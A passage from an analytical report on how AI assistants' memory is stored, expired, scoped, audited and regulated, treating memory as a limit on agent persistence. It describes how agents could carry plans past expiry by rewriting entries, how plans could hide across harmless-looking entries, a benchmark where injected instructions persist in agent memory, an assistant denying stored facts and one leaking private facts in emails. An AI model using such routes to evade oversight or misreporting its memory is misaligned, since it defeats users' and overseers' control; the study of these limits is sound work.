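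The change also weakened automatic expiry. Enterprise owners can set a retention period, after which Claude deletes chats. If a company chose 30 days and an employee told Claude on 1 March that a client was about to leave, Claude would delete the chat after 31 March. Under the old rule, the fact would then have disappeared from the summary too. The new entries remain after the chat is deleted. In August 2026, Anthropic did not offer them to organisations with custom retention agreements.

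By November these organisations could have the new memory if they used the merged version of chat and Cowork. With the new memory, a retention period that covers chats also covers account memory, but the period runs separately for each entry, and Claude deletes an entry that nobody has updated within it. If Claude revised the entry about the client on 20 March, the 30 days would run to 19 April, well after the chat had gone. This is close to renewable expiry, except that the period restarts when an entry is updated, not when it is read. Since Claude makes most of the updates itself, entries about live work are the most likely to last.

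Project memory is exempt even from this and lasts until someone deletes the project. Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* also explains that chats inside a project follow the project's retention period instead of the one for ordinary chats. By default, a project has no end date, so an employee can keep a chat from being deleted by moving it into a project.

Owners can also no longer clear memory by turning it off for the organisation. In August, doing so immediately deleted every member's entries. In the November version the entries stay, and an owner who later reverses the decision gives Claude access to them again. Until then, members can neither see their entries nor remove them, and some projects keep using their own memory.

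Users can read every entry in their own memory, but owners cannot view or edit a member's memories. Enterprise logs record when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation, but not when a member changes an entry. Standard exports of conversation history include memory entries, so organisations do have some access to them.

This protects employees, whose entries may mention colleagues or their own work habits. It is less helpful to a manager who wants to know what an agent remembers from week to week. If an employee corrects an entry after Claude has acted on it, the log will not show the correction. It would be difficult here to meet Ding and colleagues' requirement that people should be able to establish what an agent knew when it acted.

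### Three projects after six months

Suppose the bakery owner has a paid individual plan and creates three projects in December. Flour is for the supplier search, Staff is for a baker on a final warning for lateness, and Second Shop is for a lease she hopes to sign. She turns off "Use account memory" for Staff and leaves the other two on the default. In an ordinary chat, she mentions that the bakery will close for two weeks in August. The table shows what a new session in June could know if Claude has saved the main facts and has not copied anything between projects in the indirect way described above.

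| Where she opens the chat | What Claude can know | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Flour | Quotes and refusals since December; the August closure | The warning; the lease |
| Staff | The baker's record since December | The August closure; the quotes; the lease |
| Second Shop | Rent offers and the bank's terms since December; the August closure | The quotes; the warning |
| Outside any project | The August closure; what Claude saved in Flour and Second Shop | The warning |

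The last column shows the limit on breadth. The baker's warning stays in Staff, as Anthropic promised in 2025. The limit can also make the work worse. A second shop would need a lot more flour, but a session in Flour has no memory of the lease, so it may keep asking for quotes on the wrong quantity until the owner mentions the lease.

By the horizon test, scoping memory to a project leaves the horizon unlimited, because the project's own memory is a channel with no end date. In June, a session in the Flour project can still use what Claude saved in December, even if the owner has deleted the December chats. Archiving the project would not end this access, because archiving keeps the project's contents and the user can restore it later.

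Projects also have other features that long work needs. A project can have its own scheduled tasks, so the owner need not start each session. Anthropic is testing a redesigned version of projects, which it extended to Team and Enterprise plans on 30 November 2026. In this version, the user describes the work in one conversation and Claude divides it among parallel threads, each of which starts with the project's files, instructions and memory. The threads can continue after the user logs off, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Brings Redesigned Claude Projects to Team and Enterprise Plans* (2026).

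Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that Claude keeps the files it delivers to the user but not the working files from a cloud session. This makes the project's memory more important, because it can carry forward information that would otherwise be lost with the working files.

An Enterprise owner can set a retention period for projects, but activity restarts it. With a 90-day period, a project that someone uses on day 80 is kept until day 170. Starting a Cowork session in the cloud from the project also restarts the period. Anthropic's list of activities that do this doesn't make clear whether a scheduled task counts as such a session. If it does, a project with a weekly task could be retained indefinitely without anyone looking at it.

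Separate memory for each project can also prevent a system from pursuing some long-term goals. Some goals take years because they involve many parts of a business, and a system that sees only flour could not work towards running the whole bakery, however long its memory lasted. This limit on how large a goal the system can pursue from inside one project is perhaps the best safety argument for isolation. But it doesn't set a time by which the system must stop, and a narrow project can still do harm over several years if, for example, it concerns payments to suppliers. The default sharing with account memory also makes the limit weaker than it was in 2025.

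Because each project's memory is isolated, the owner can delete Flour and its entire memory in one step, whereas getting ChatGPT to forget the sale of her business meant checking at least five places. If she created a project for a single job, turned off account memory and deleted the project when the job was done, she would come close to a hard expiry, though copies could survive outside the project, for example in emails Claude had sent to suppliers. She would also have to remember to delete the project, because she cannot set an end date in advance. Anthropic offers custom retention periods only to Enterprise customers.

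## GitHub Copilot's 28-day expiry

Of the three products, only GitHub Copilot deletes memories automatically for every user. According to GitHub's announcements, the limit is 28 days, but an entry that Copilot keeps using may never expire.

GitHub hosts code in repositories, each holding one project's files and their history. Developers usually propose changes by opening a pull request, which colleagues review before merging. Three features of Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, share one memory: an agent that writes code and opens pull requests, a reviewer that comments on them, and a tool that developers run in a terminal.

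### Storing and checking a fact

GitHub's engineering blog illustrates Copilot's memory with a version number, v2.1.4, that appears in three files: the code that customers install, the server code and the documentation. An experienced developer opens a pull request that updates all three. Copilot's reviewer detects the pattern and saves an entry with four parts: a subject, the fact that the version must match in all three files, the file and line number of each copy, and a reason to remember it.

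When a new session starts in that repository, the software loads the most recent entries into the model's context. Before applying one, the agent is supposed to open the cited lines and check that they still support the fact. If they do, it can use the entry, so the reviewer can point out the other two files when a less experienced developer changes the number in only one. If the lines contradict the fact or no longer exist, GitHub's instructions encourage the agent to store a corrected version.

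GitHub considered a separate service to merge duplicates, resolve conflicts and remove outdated entries, but decided this would be too complicated and expensive. Checking an entry against the code takes only a few quick reads. The check also helps when a software team tries a convention and then abandons it, as often happens. Copilot can store facts from unmerged pull requests, but it should ignore them unless the current code supports them.

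To test the check, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries in every case. This is good evidence that the check catches outdated or clumsy entries, but weaker evidence that it would catch a false memory if an attacker also planted a line of code that appears to support it.

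Facts stay within their repository, much as Claude keeps a separate memory for each project. Copilot stores facts only from the work of people who can change the code, and uses them only for people who can read it. GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) announced in May that Copilot can now also store a person's preferences, such as how they like to structure pull requests, and apply them in every repository where that person works. Code usually cannot confirm a preference, so Copilot judges for itself whether one still applies.

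### Individual consent, shared memory

Users originally had to switch the memory on. GitHub offered it to individual subscribers in December 2025 (*Copilot memory early access for Pro and Pro+*) and extended it to all paid plans in January 2026, still off by default. In March, GitHub turned it on by default for Pro and Pro+, the individual plans. On company plans, an administrator has to allow it first. It is then on for each member who does not opt out.

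Each contributor decides whether to use memory, but the facts Copilot stores while working for one contributor are available to everyone else on that repository who has memory on. A developer who opts out can stop Copilot from storing facts during their own sessions, but a colleague's session can still store facts about code that the developer wrote. The new default in March therefore also affected repositories whose owners had made no decision about memory.

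Those owners could delete facts, but they could not turn memory off for the repository until late May, when GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) announced a switch for it. The switch stops Copilot from storing or reading facts in that repository but does not delete existing ones. The 28-day timer should eventually remove them, since no session can use them while memory is off.

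Repository owners can read the list of facts in the settings and delete any of them for everyone. Other contributors can only ask Copilot to forget something, which, according to VS Code's documentation, marks the entry down but does not delete it. The rule is reasonable, because one person in a chat should not be able to erase something the whole team relies on. But a user who asks a system to forget something will probably assume that it has done so. Ding and colleagues point out that a record with a lower ranking remains in the store, where the right query can still retrieve it. Since May, Copilot has told users who ask it to forget something where to find the setting that deletes the entry.

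According to GitHub, administrators on its business plans can export and delete the preferences Copilot has stored about their staff, whereas an organisation's owners cannot view or edit Claude's memories. The administrators' access makes it easier to audit what Copilot remembers, but gives employees less privacy.

### The clock restarts

In January 2026, GitHub said that memories would be "Automatically expired after 28 days to prevent stale information". Its March announcement also gave a 28-day limit without mentioning renewal, so readers of either announcement could reasonably have expected a fixed expiry date. The current documentation instead gives the renewable limit described earlier, which is 28 days without use.

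Renewal was part of the design from the beginning. According to the engineering post recommended in the January announcement, GitHub encouraged agents to store a useful entry again after checking it, to refresh its timestamp. Agents can now vote for the existing entry instead, which avoids a duplicate.

Suppose Copilot stores an entry on day 0 and every successful use restarts the clock:

| Days on which Copilot uses the entry | Day it disappears |
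|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| 20 | 48 |
| 20 and 40 | 68 |
| Every seventh day | Never, while the weekly use continues |

An entry disappears once it has gone 28 days without use. The loading rule probably helps active entries too. If Copilot loads the most recent entries first and each use refreshes the timestamp, it is most likely to load recently used entries again.

Whether a long project loses its memories depends on pauses in the work, not on how long the project has run. A team that stops for five weeks in the summer may come back to an empty memory. This suits GitHub's goal of accuracy and leaves room for newer entries.

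VS Code's documentation advises against keeping temporary task status in persistent memory. If agents followed this advice, it would limit long projects more than the 28-day expiry does, because a new session would know the repository's conventions but not how far the last session had got. But GitHub built the storage tool for anything likely to affect future tasks, which would include a note that six of nine pages now use the new payment system. Microsoft's older agent for VS Code keeps plans in a separate place that lasts only as long as the conversation. That is a much firmer barrier to carrying plans into a new session, but Microsoft will remove this version of the agent in February 2027.

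### Why a fixed date is not enough

Even if GitHub dropped renewal and every entry expired exactly 28 days after Copilot stored it, an agent could write the same content into a new entry, as in the horizon test.

Suppose a Copilot agent is moving the bakery's website to a new payment provider. On 1 March it records that three of the nine pages are done, in a note that expires on 29 March. On 25 March another session reads the note, moves three more pages and stores a new note that six are done, which lasts until 22 April. The first note expires on time, but the project loses nothing, and later sessions can do the same for as long as the work continues. The agent can do this without trying to avoid the limit, just by following GitHub's instruction to replace an outdated entry with a corrected one.

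Models also routinely copy information into other memories. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted secrets such as door codes in conversations and let language models write memories from them. They then made the original messages permanently unreadable and gave an attacker access to all the stored files. With the largest model they tested, the attacker still recovered 67 of 71 secrets from what the model had written. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests for such leftover copies by deleting a raw entry, checking that it is gone and asking a model for the information.

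Hard expiry therefore needs a rule for copies: whatever an agent writes after reading an entry must expire no later than that entry. If a session has loaded entries that expire on dates E₁ to Eₙ, anything it stores would get the date

E = min(E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ, today + 28 days)

Under this rule, the bakery agent's second note would expire on 29 March along with the first, so neither would be available in a session on 30 March.

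A paraphrase can carry the same information in different words, so it is hard to tell what counts as a copy. Ameur and colleagues avoid this judgment by treating everything in the model's context when it wrote a memory as a source of that memory. They also tried counting only the three most similar items as sources, but this gives no guarantee, since the model may have used a detail from a fourth. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) also proposes tracking what was in the context, so that deleting a message deletes whatever the model derived from it.

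Ameur and colleagues enforce their rule by encrypting each memory with a key calculated partly from the keys of the memory's sources. When someone deletes a message, the system destroys what it needs to calculate that message's key. Every memory derived from the message then becomes unreadable, even in backups, so the system never has to find the copies. With this method, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. Ameur and colleagues designed it for requests to forget, but a system could presumably also destroy keys on a schedule.

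The disadvantage is that this also erases memories that were written while the deleted message was in the context but didn't use it. If someone deletes a random share p of the messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. For memories written from four messages at a time, deleting 1% of messages should leave 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of the memories. That is a loss of about 4%, and Ameur and colleagues measured 3.8%. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory depended on more than a hundred messages, and deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the memories.

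Inherited dates could do even more damage in a system like Copilot, which loads stored entries at the start of each session. If the first entry dates from day 0 and every session loads the whole store, everything the agent writes before day 28 would inherit day 28 as its expiry date. The entire store would empty on that day and, in effect, every 28 days after that.

That would limit how long a project could continue through memory alone. It would be very inconvenient for an assistant that is meant to know its user. Copilot would lose less, because most of its facts come from the code and an agent could work them out again by reading it. For the same reason, the wipe would not achieve much on its own. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that no storage scheme can remove information that other sources also contain, and in software the repository is one of those sources. The files that an agent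 writes there do not expire. VS Code is testing an option that keeps Copilot's repository facts in one of those files, where GitHub's memory settings and company policies do not apply.

### Lifetimes that builders can set

Google and Amazon sell memory as a component for companies that build their own agents, and builders can limit how long it lasts. In Google's Memory Bank, memories do not expire unless the builder sets a date or a lifetime. Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank* explains that the simplest setting gives every memory the same lifetime and restarts the clock whenever the system updates the memory. With a 30-day lifetime, a memory created on 1 June and updated on 20 June lasts until 20 July. Reading a memory does not restart the clock. Claude's Enterprise retention periods are also renewable.

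A builder can instead set separate lifetimes for creating and for updating memories. If the builder leaves out the lifetime for updates, an update doesn't change the expiry date, so the memory from 1 June still disappears on 1 July. This fixed date comes closer to hard expiry than anything in ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, but it does not extend to copies. Memory Bank can merge new information into an existing memory, so some restatements would keep the old date, but one stored as a separate memory would get its own 30 days.

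AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a similar component called AgentCore, which stores raw conversations separately from long-term memories. Raw conversations expire after a fixed period of 7 to 365 days (90 by default), according to AWS's *class Memory (construct)*. A background process extracts facts, preferences and summaries from them, which AgentCore keeps across sessions, according to AWS's *Memory types*. AgentCore does not delete these long-term memories automatically, so they can outlast the conversations they came from.

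AWS's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory* gives builders a program to run every night. It first deletes every long-term memory older than 90 days, regardless of use, which AWS calls a "hard ceiling". It then scores the remaining memories by age and by how recently and how often agents have used them. A language model merges the low-scoring ones into a new memory, and the program deletes the originals.

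AWS intended the merging to save useful facts from idle memories, but it also undermines the 90-day ceiling. AWS estimates that an unused memory's score falls below the threshold after about 45 days. The program then merges it into a new memory with a new creation date, which can keep the information for up to another 90 days, and the same can happen again. On the default settings, an agent's most-used memories keep a high score, so the program doesn't merge them and deletes them at 90 days, while information from unused memories can last longer.

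### What an agent loses without memory

GitHub tested whether memory helps by running Copilot's reviewer on past pull requests, after agents had filled its memory by working on earlier tasks in the same repositories. It included an unusually large number of memories from abandoned work to make the test harder. Memory increased the reviewer's precision (the share of its findings that were correct) by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%.

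GitHub then compared Copilot with and without memory in developers' everyday work. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it did not. They gave positive feedback on 77% of Copilot's code review comments with memory and 75% without. GitHub calculates that if memory made no difference, results like these would occur less than once in 100,000 tests.

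GitHub ran these tests on its own product. A merged pull request is one that a developer accepted, but it may still contain bugs. GitHub compared Copilot only with and without memory. It did not test memory that never expires or that expires after a week, so the results do not show whether the 28-day timer is useful. This gap is common, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes forgetting as the least-measured part of memory. It warns that an agent can complete a task while a deleted fact still influences its work.

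Independent tests of other memory systems found less consistent benefits. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems. Each recorded what an agent learned from earlier tasks in an open-source project, and the agent then attempted a new task from the same project. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it solved 35.3% without memory and up to 42.6% with it. On 50 tasks that it could usually solve, memory did not help when the history included unrelated work, with success rates of 94.0% without memory and about 93.4% on average with it.

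They also examined failed attempts and found 115 in which memory had visibly contributed to the mistake. Most often, the agent applied an earlier solution to the wrong part of the program. A citation check can catch a memory that is no longer true, but not an accurate memory that doesn't apply to the task. GitHub also asks its agents to check relevance, which is harder to judge.

*VibeMemBench* (2026), from researchers at Alibaba and the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, covers 111 coding tasks, all chosen because the researchers had found earlier work that helped with them. When they gave that work directly to the agent, four of the five models solved 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points more tasks, though gains this small could be due to chance. When memory systems had to find the useful work themselves, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system did no better than the same model without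 memory.

Neither benchmark reported results for Copilot's memory, and both used separate tasks with a clear end. On tasks like these, a developer who turned memory off would probably lose a few percentage points at most. The loss should be greater in a project that spans several sessions.

In MemDev-Bench, the agent needed about a third fewer steps when Chen and colleagues gave it the full records of its earlier work instead of condensed memories. They think this is because condensed memories leave out things like failed attempts and test results.

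## An audit of what users can see and delete in five assistants

Most of the evidence on what assistants remember has come from the companies that make them. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five assistants from the outside in *FORGETMENOT*. They told each one a set of invented personal facts, compared what it could repeat with what its memory page showed, then deleted everything they could and asked again. Four of the five could repeat far more than their memory pages showed, and all five still repeated at least a few facts after deletion.

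The audit covered ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, the companion app Replika, and Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant separate from GitHub Copilot.

### How the audit worked

Jarin and colleagues invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, including a birth date, blood type, credit score, favourite food and history of drug use. They picked unusual values so that a correct answer would probably come from memory. A language model wrote conversations in which these people mentioned the facts while asking for help with everyday tasks, such as an email or a budget. Software then typed the conversations into free accounts on the assistants' websites.

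The conversations came in two versions, both written to represent a person who did not want anything stored. In the first, the person never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the second, the person pasted in their own document, which contained words such as "remember", and asked for help with it.

Next, the researchers deleted the chats but left memory on. To look for the facts, they read the memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered about the user, and then asked about each attribute separately. A fact counted as stored if it turned up in any of these ways. They also tried less direct requests, such as a task that called for the fact, but left the results out of the storage figures.

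Finally, they deleted the memories as well, waited 48 hours and repeated the questions. They ran each set of questions three times. The audit took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

### What the assistants kept and what they showed

The table covers the first version, in which nobody used the word "remember".

| Assistant | Stored | Shown on the memory page | Gap, in percentage points | Answers that gave the fact after full deletion |
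|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 40.9 | 26.7% |
| Replika | 59.0% | 38.6% | 20.4 | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 39.8 | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 33.7 | 0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 6.0 | 0.6% |

The "stored" and "shown" columns are shares of the 83 attributes, and the gap is the difference between them. The last column is the share of answers in which the assistant still gave the right fact when the researchers asked about each attribute directly. It is not comparable with the first column, because an assistant that gives a fact in one attempt out of three has stored it, but only a third of its answers count in the last column.

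Of the 83 facts a user told ChatGPT, the memory page showed 33, but ChatGPT had kept another 34 that the page did not show. It probably stored some of these in the running summary of past chats that Willison got it to print in 2025, which was separate from the list of saved memories.

On average, the five assistants' memory pages showed about 21% of the attributes, while the assistants had stored 49%, so users could see less than half of what was stored. Jarin and colleagues put the average gap at around 20%, which makes it sound smaller because their figure is in percentage points and compares the memory page only with the answers to separate questions.

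Claude came closest to showing everything it had stored. Its memory page listed 21 facts, and questioning Claude revealed only five more. A memory page can therefore nearly match the store, at least when the store is small. Claude kept the fewest facts of the five assistants, but they included all the financial ones, which covered income, credit score and bank account.

Asking the assistant what it remembers is a poor substitute for the memory page. Companies recommend this question in their documentation, but it revealed only 6.0% of the attributes from Claude and 31.3% from ChatGPT, less than their pages showed. It revealed more than the pages for Gemini and Copilot, whose pages showed none of the facts. Separate questions revealed more, but a user has to know what to ask about, and the assistant may wrongly deny having stored something. Copilot said it had not stored the user's birth date,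 then gave it in reply to a less direct request.

In the second version, the pasted documents made most assistants store more. Copilot's share of attributes stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, Claude's from 31.3% to 47.0% and Gemini's from 33.7% to 44.6%. ChatGPT's rose only slightly, to 84.3%, and Replika's fell. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from the ordinary conversations, but stored half of those in the documents. The assistants seem to have treated text in the documents as instructions from the user.

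### What deletion left behind

Jarin and colleagues conclude that complete deletion substantially reduces leakage, which is true of Claude and Gemini but hardly of Copilot. With the chats deleted but memory still on, Copilot gave the right fact in 24.8% of its answers to direct questions. After the researchers also emptied its memory, the share was 23.8%. ChatGPT's share fell from 35.0% to 26.7%, Claude's from 10.1% to 0.6% and Gemini's from 10.3% to zero, although Gemini still revealed facts in 2.9% of its replies to indirect requests.

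Copilot's result may have occurred because its memory page listed nothing after the ordinary conversations, so the delete button had nothing to act on. After the pasted documents, the page listed 39.8% of the attributes, and deletion cut the share of revealing answers from 33.3% to 1.9%. If this explanation is right, Copilot's users could delete only what they could see, so incomplete memory pages limit deletion as well as inspection.

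Some of the remaining information was sensitive. ChatGPT still mentioned ulcerative colitis, drug use and the approval of a work visa. Replika still gave the right answer about mental health roughly 69% of the time.

A test after 48 hours cannot distinguish a failed deletion from a slow one. OpenAI allows 30 days for some deletions, so some of what ChatGPT revealed might have disappeared by the end of the month.

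Gemini's results also suggest a delay. The option to delete all its memories was unavailable, so the researchers could only repeat the procedure they had used to clear its chats. Gemini could still recall a third of the attributes after the first round but gave none in reply to direct questions after the second. The 48-hour wait may explain the difference.

A delay in deleting a memory is a minor privacy problem if the company meets its deadline. It is more serious when deletion is meant to limit an AI's agency, because a session that reads the leftover copy before it is removed can save it again and continue the project.

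### Stored facts in Gemini's emails

The researchers also tested whether an assistant's actions could leak stored facts. Only Gemini would send an email on its own, so they ran this test only on Gemini, with all its memory switched on and after the conversations with pasted documents. They counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in the email that arrived but nowhere in the session that produced the email.

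Gemini leaked 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) in at least one email. Across all attempts, 31.9% of emails included the relevant attribute. The leaked facts included a home address, a mother's maiden name, treatment after a miscarriage and a family's rejection of a son who had come out as gay. Gemini leaked only 10% of identifiers.

These rates are higher than an ordinary user should expect, because the researchers were trying to draw the facts out. But the test shows how an assistant that has both memory and permission to act can disclose private facts. In the example from the section on ChatGPT, the bakery owner mentions in a chat that she may sell the business. If her assistant also emails flour suppliers for her, it could repeat that remark to a firm deciding how much credit to give her, and deleting the memory afterwards would not undo the email.

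### How far to trust the figures

Jarin and colleagues acknowledge that two invented people are a small sample. They used only free accounts, and the products were changing during the audit. Anthropic replaced Claude's daily summary with separate entries in July. Meta AI and Perplexity were on the original list but dropped their memory features before the audit ended. The percentages therefore describe the free versions of five products in the summer of 2026 and may not hold for current versions.

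GPT-4.1 classified each answer by whether it revealed a fact. Two people independently labelled 500 answers and settled their disagreements, and GPT-4.1 matched their labels 99% of the time. That is accurate enough for all but the smallest results. Claude's 0.6% after deletion is below GPT-4.1's error rate, so it is not clearly different from zero.

A lucky guess could count as a leak. Jarin and colleagues chose rare values, rejected identity numbers with obvious patterns and used GPT-2, a small language model, to check that the values were improbable. An assistant is unlikely to guess ulcerative colitis, but some attributes, such as gender, marital status and the number of adults in a household, have few possible values. They report no control account that had never been told the facts, which would have shown how often an assistant guesses correctly.

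Claude and Gemini provide a rough baseline for guessing. After full deletion, they answered almost none of the same direct questions correctly, so guessing alone does not produce many correct answers. ChatGPT may guess more readily, which would inflate its 26.7%, but probably not by enough to explain most of it. The storage figures could also be too low, since an assistant may decline to repeat something it has stored. The large differences between assistants are probably real, but differences of a few points mean little.

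### Who asked for the memories

Jarin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that users had not asked for 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported this from a study of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who used their right under EU law to get a copy of their data and then donated it. Of the 80, 65 had memory entries, 2,050 in all.

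The researchers searched the message that triggered each entry for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory". They found such phrases for 84 entries, about 4%, and attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT. The phrases they list are English, but many participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, largely answered that doubt. They examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, searching in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowing for misspellings, and found that 95.36% of the entries followed no request. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, puts the share of requested entries even lower, at 0.6% of 12,112. That analysis also has 766 users with memories and seems to draw on the same donated files, so it is not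 independent confirmation. The two shares differ several times over, so the exact figure evidently depends on how one defines a request.

The count doesn't establish Zaman and Hoque's conclusion that ChatGPT stored these entries without consent. Many people who never type "remember" may be happy for an assistant to save details about them, and OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT would. Dash and colleagues also found the entries mostly faithful to the conversations. When a language model compared the entries with each user's full history, it rated 77% as stating or paraphrasing something the user had said, and 9% as having weak support or none. In one case a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

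An entry can be faithful to what the user said and still mislead later. Zaman and Hoque describe ChatGPT recording passing complaints as lasting traits, for example that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough".

These studies counted entries that ChatGPT saved one by one, which users could read and delete. Jarin and colleagues found a separate problem, a further store that users could not see. Counting saved entries is now a less useful measure, because OpenAI's newer memory updates itself in the background without waiting for requests.

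### Whether anyone reads the page

Even a complete memory page protects only people who open it. None of these studies measured how many users do, so the evidence is indirect and comes mainly from interviews.

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them, which suggests they had not been checking regularly. Most users assume that what they say stays within one chat, according to research that Zaman and Hoque cite, so they have no reason to look for a memory page. ChatGPT can show a notice when it saves something, but in Zaman and Hoque's own tests the notice did not always appear.

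Participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study about sharing a disability with an assistant, wanted to see what the assistant stored. One called the ability to view and delete memories "a safety net, a safeguard". Another wanted a single button in each chat instead of several screens of settings. People who say they want a memory page may still not read it, and the study did not track whether participants did.

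Many users seem to protect themselves before the assistant stores anything. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a main strategy was to decide beforehand what to tell the assistant. That may work for a health problem, but it cannot work for notes the agent writes itself.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, propose a way to avoid depending on review. They collected 179 cases in which 146 people had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories. They then built FENCE, a filter for which the user chooses categories once. It keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory, but the assistant can still use the information during that conversation.

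Fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary review, and found FENCE easier to use and to trust. The sample is small, but the reasoning is persuasive, because users who rely on review must first find out what the assistant has kept, while users who set a rule don't have to. As a limit on agency, FENCE has the same weakness as Claude's list of sensitive subjects. Xu and colleagues built FENCE's categories from things people regretted sharing, so the filter would probably let an agent's working notes through.

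Companies also have reasons not to show everything. Mikhail Parakhin, who had worked on Microsoft's Bing, recalled in a remark posted on Willison's blog (2025) that the team first planned to let users see and edit their profiles. They "quickly learned that people are ridiculously sensitive". Users objected to descriptions such as having narcissistic tendencies, so the team hid the profiles. Hiding an unflattering description may spare a user's feelings, but she can't correct it, and it can still affect the answers she gets.

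### Recognising a plan

Personal facts are easy to audit because the researchers know exactly what they entered. Goals and plans are harder to audit, and Jarin and colleagues did not test them. Their results show how far a user can trust the memory page, but are little evidence of whether an assistant could keep a project going.

Inspecting an agent's memory would work as oversight only if the page shows everything the agent can use, someone reads it, and the reader can recognise a plan in it. The audit casts doubt on the first condition for every assistant except perhaps Claude, and the interviews cast doubt on the second. The third has been studied less, though the contents of real memories give some idea of how hard it is to meet.

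Dash and colleagues found that 52% of the entries recorded something about the user's state of mind. Of these, 73% concerned desires, which include preferences and goals, and 16% concerned intentions. A typical entry records that the user is preparing for a job interview. An assistant that only answers questions would use this only as a description of the user, but an agent that looks for ways to help before anyone asks could treat it as a goal. A user reading the memory page would see nothing unusual in the entry in either case.

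The parts of a plan may also look harmless separately. Garimella makes a similar point about privacy. A user's city, employer and husband's name are unremarkable as separate entries, but together they may identify her. Of the 577 users with at least three memories, 83% were at medium risk of identification in this way. A plan that an agent spread over a dozen entries would be similarly hard to notice, and some of it would probably be in files or a mailbox that the page does not cover.

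Garimella also found two entries that contained working credentials, one of them a student's database username and password. These entries are an embarrassing privacy slip, but they also matter for agency because memory can store the means to act, which the first section treated as a separate requirement.

Entries can also come from someone other than the user. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an instruction from outside material could settle in an agent's memory and affect later work. It used two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models from 2025. Agents that had kept such an instruction from a document or web page followed it in a later session, with the original material gone, in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the agent and model. On average, in 56% of cases the agent followed the instruction, finished its assigned task and did nothing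 visibly odd. These rates cover only cases in which the agent had kept the instruction, and the test asked agents to adopt the working rules they came across, so they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. But they do show that watching an agent's work may not reveal a bad entry. The entry itself may look like routine bookkeeping, such as a note about which account a supplier uses.

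Jarin and colleagues' method could be adapted to test agency. A researcher could invent a bakery owner who is looking for flour, let the assistant work on the search for a week, delete the project through every control the product offers, and then see whether a later session resumes the search. To test the memory page, the researcher could ask people who had not seen the conversations to read it and say what the assistant was trying to do.

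## Data-protection law and a court order against deletion

People in Europe have legal rights over what an assistant remembers, whatever controls its maker offers. The users in Dash and colleagues' study got copies of their ChatGPT data through the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The GDPR regulates what organisations do with personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. It has applied since 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

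### A legal counterpart for each measure

Each of the four memory measures resembles a rule in the GDPR:

| Memory measure | Rule in the GDPR | Key words | Similar product control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in storage | Consent (Articles 6, 7 and 13) | "withdraw consent at any time" | Claude's setting for sensitive subjects |
| Scoping | Purpose limitation (Article 5) | "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" | Separate memory for each project in Claude and ChatGPT |
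| Expiry | Storage limitation (Article 5) | "for no longer than is necessary" | GitHub Copilot's 28-day timer |
| User review and deletion | Access, correction and erasure (Articles 15 to 17) | "access to and rectification or erasure of personal data" | Memory pages and delete buttons |

Opt-in storage matches data-protection law least closely. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and a company may argue instead that it needs the data to provide the service or has a legitimate interest in it. Memory that is on by default is therefore not automatically unlawful. If a company relies on consent, the person must give it through a clear action, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. For data about health, religion and some other sensitive subjects, a company usually needs explicit consent.

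Scoping separates information by project, whereas the GDPR separates it by purpose. Companies define these purposes themselves, and a purpose as broad as personalising an assistant could cover almost any use of anything the user has typed.

The GDPR does not set a fixed storage period. When a company collects data, it must tell people how long it will keep the data or, if it cannot, how it will decide. According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, the company must erase data once the data has served its purpose, even if nobody asks, which is stricter than offering a delete button. But the company may keep the data for as long as the purpose lasts, so the rule is closer to renewable expiry than to hard expiry. If the bakery's search for flour takes three years, the assistant may keep a sales representative's phone number for three years.

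Under the right of access, a user can ask for all the personal data a company holds about her, including data that the memory page doesn't show. The company normally has a month to answer. It can refuse to erase data in some circumstances, for example if EU law requires it to keep the data or it needs the data for a legal claim.

### Plans that contain no personal data

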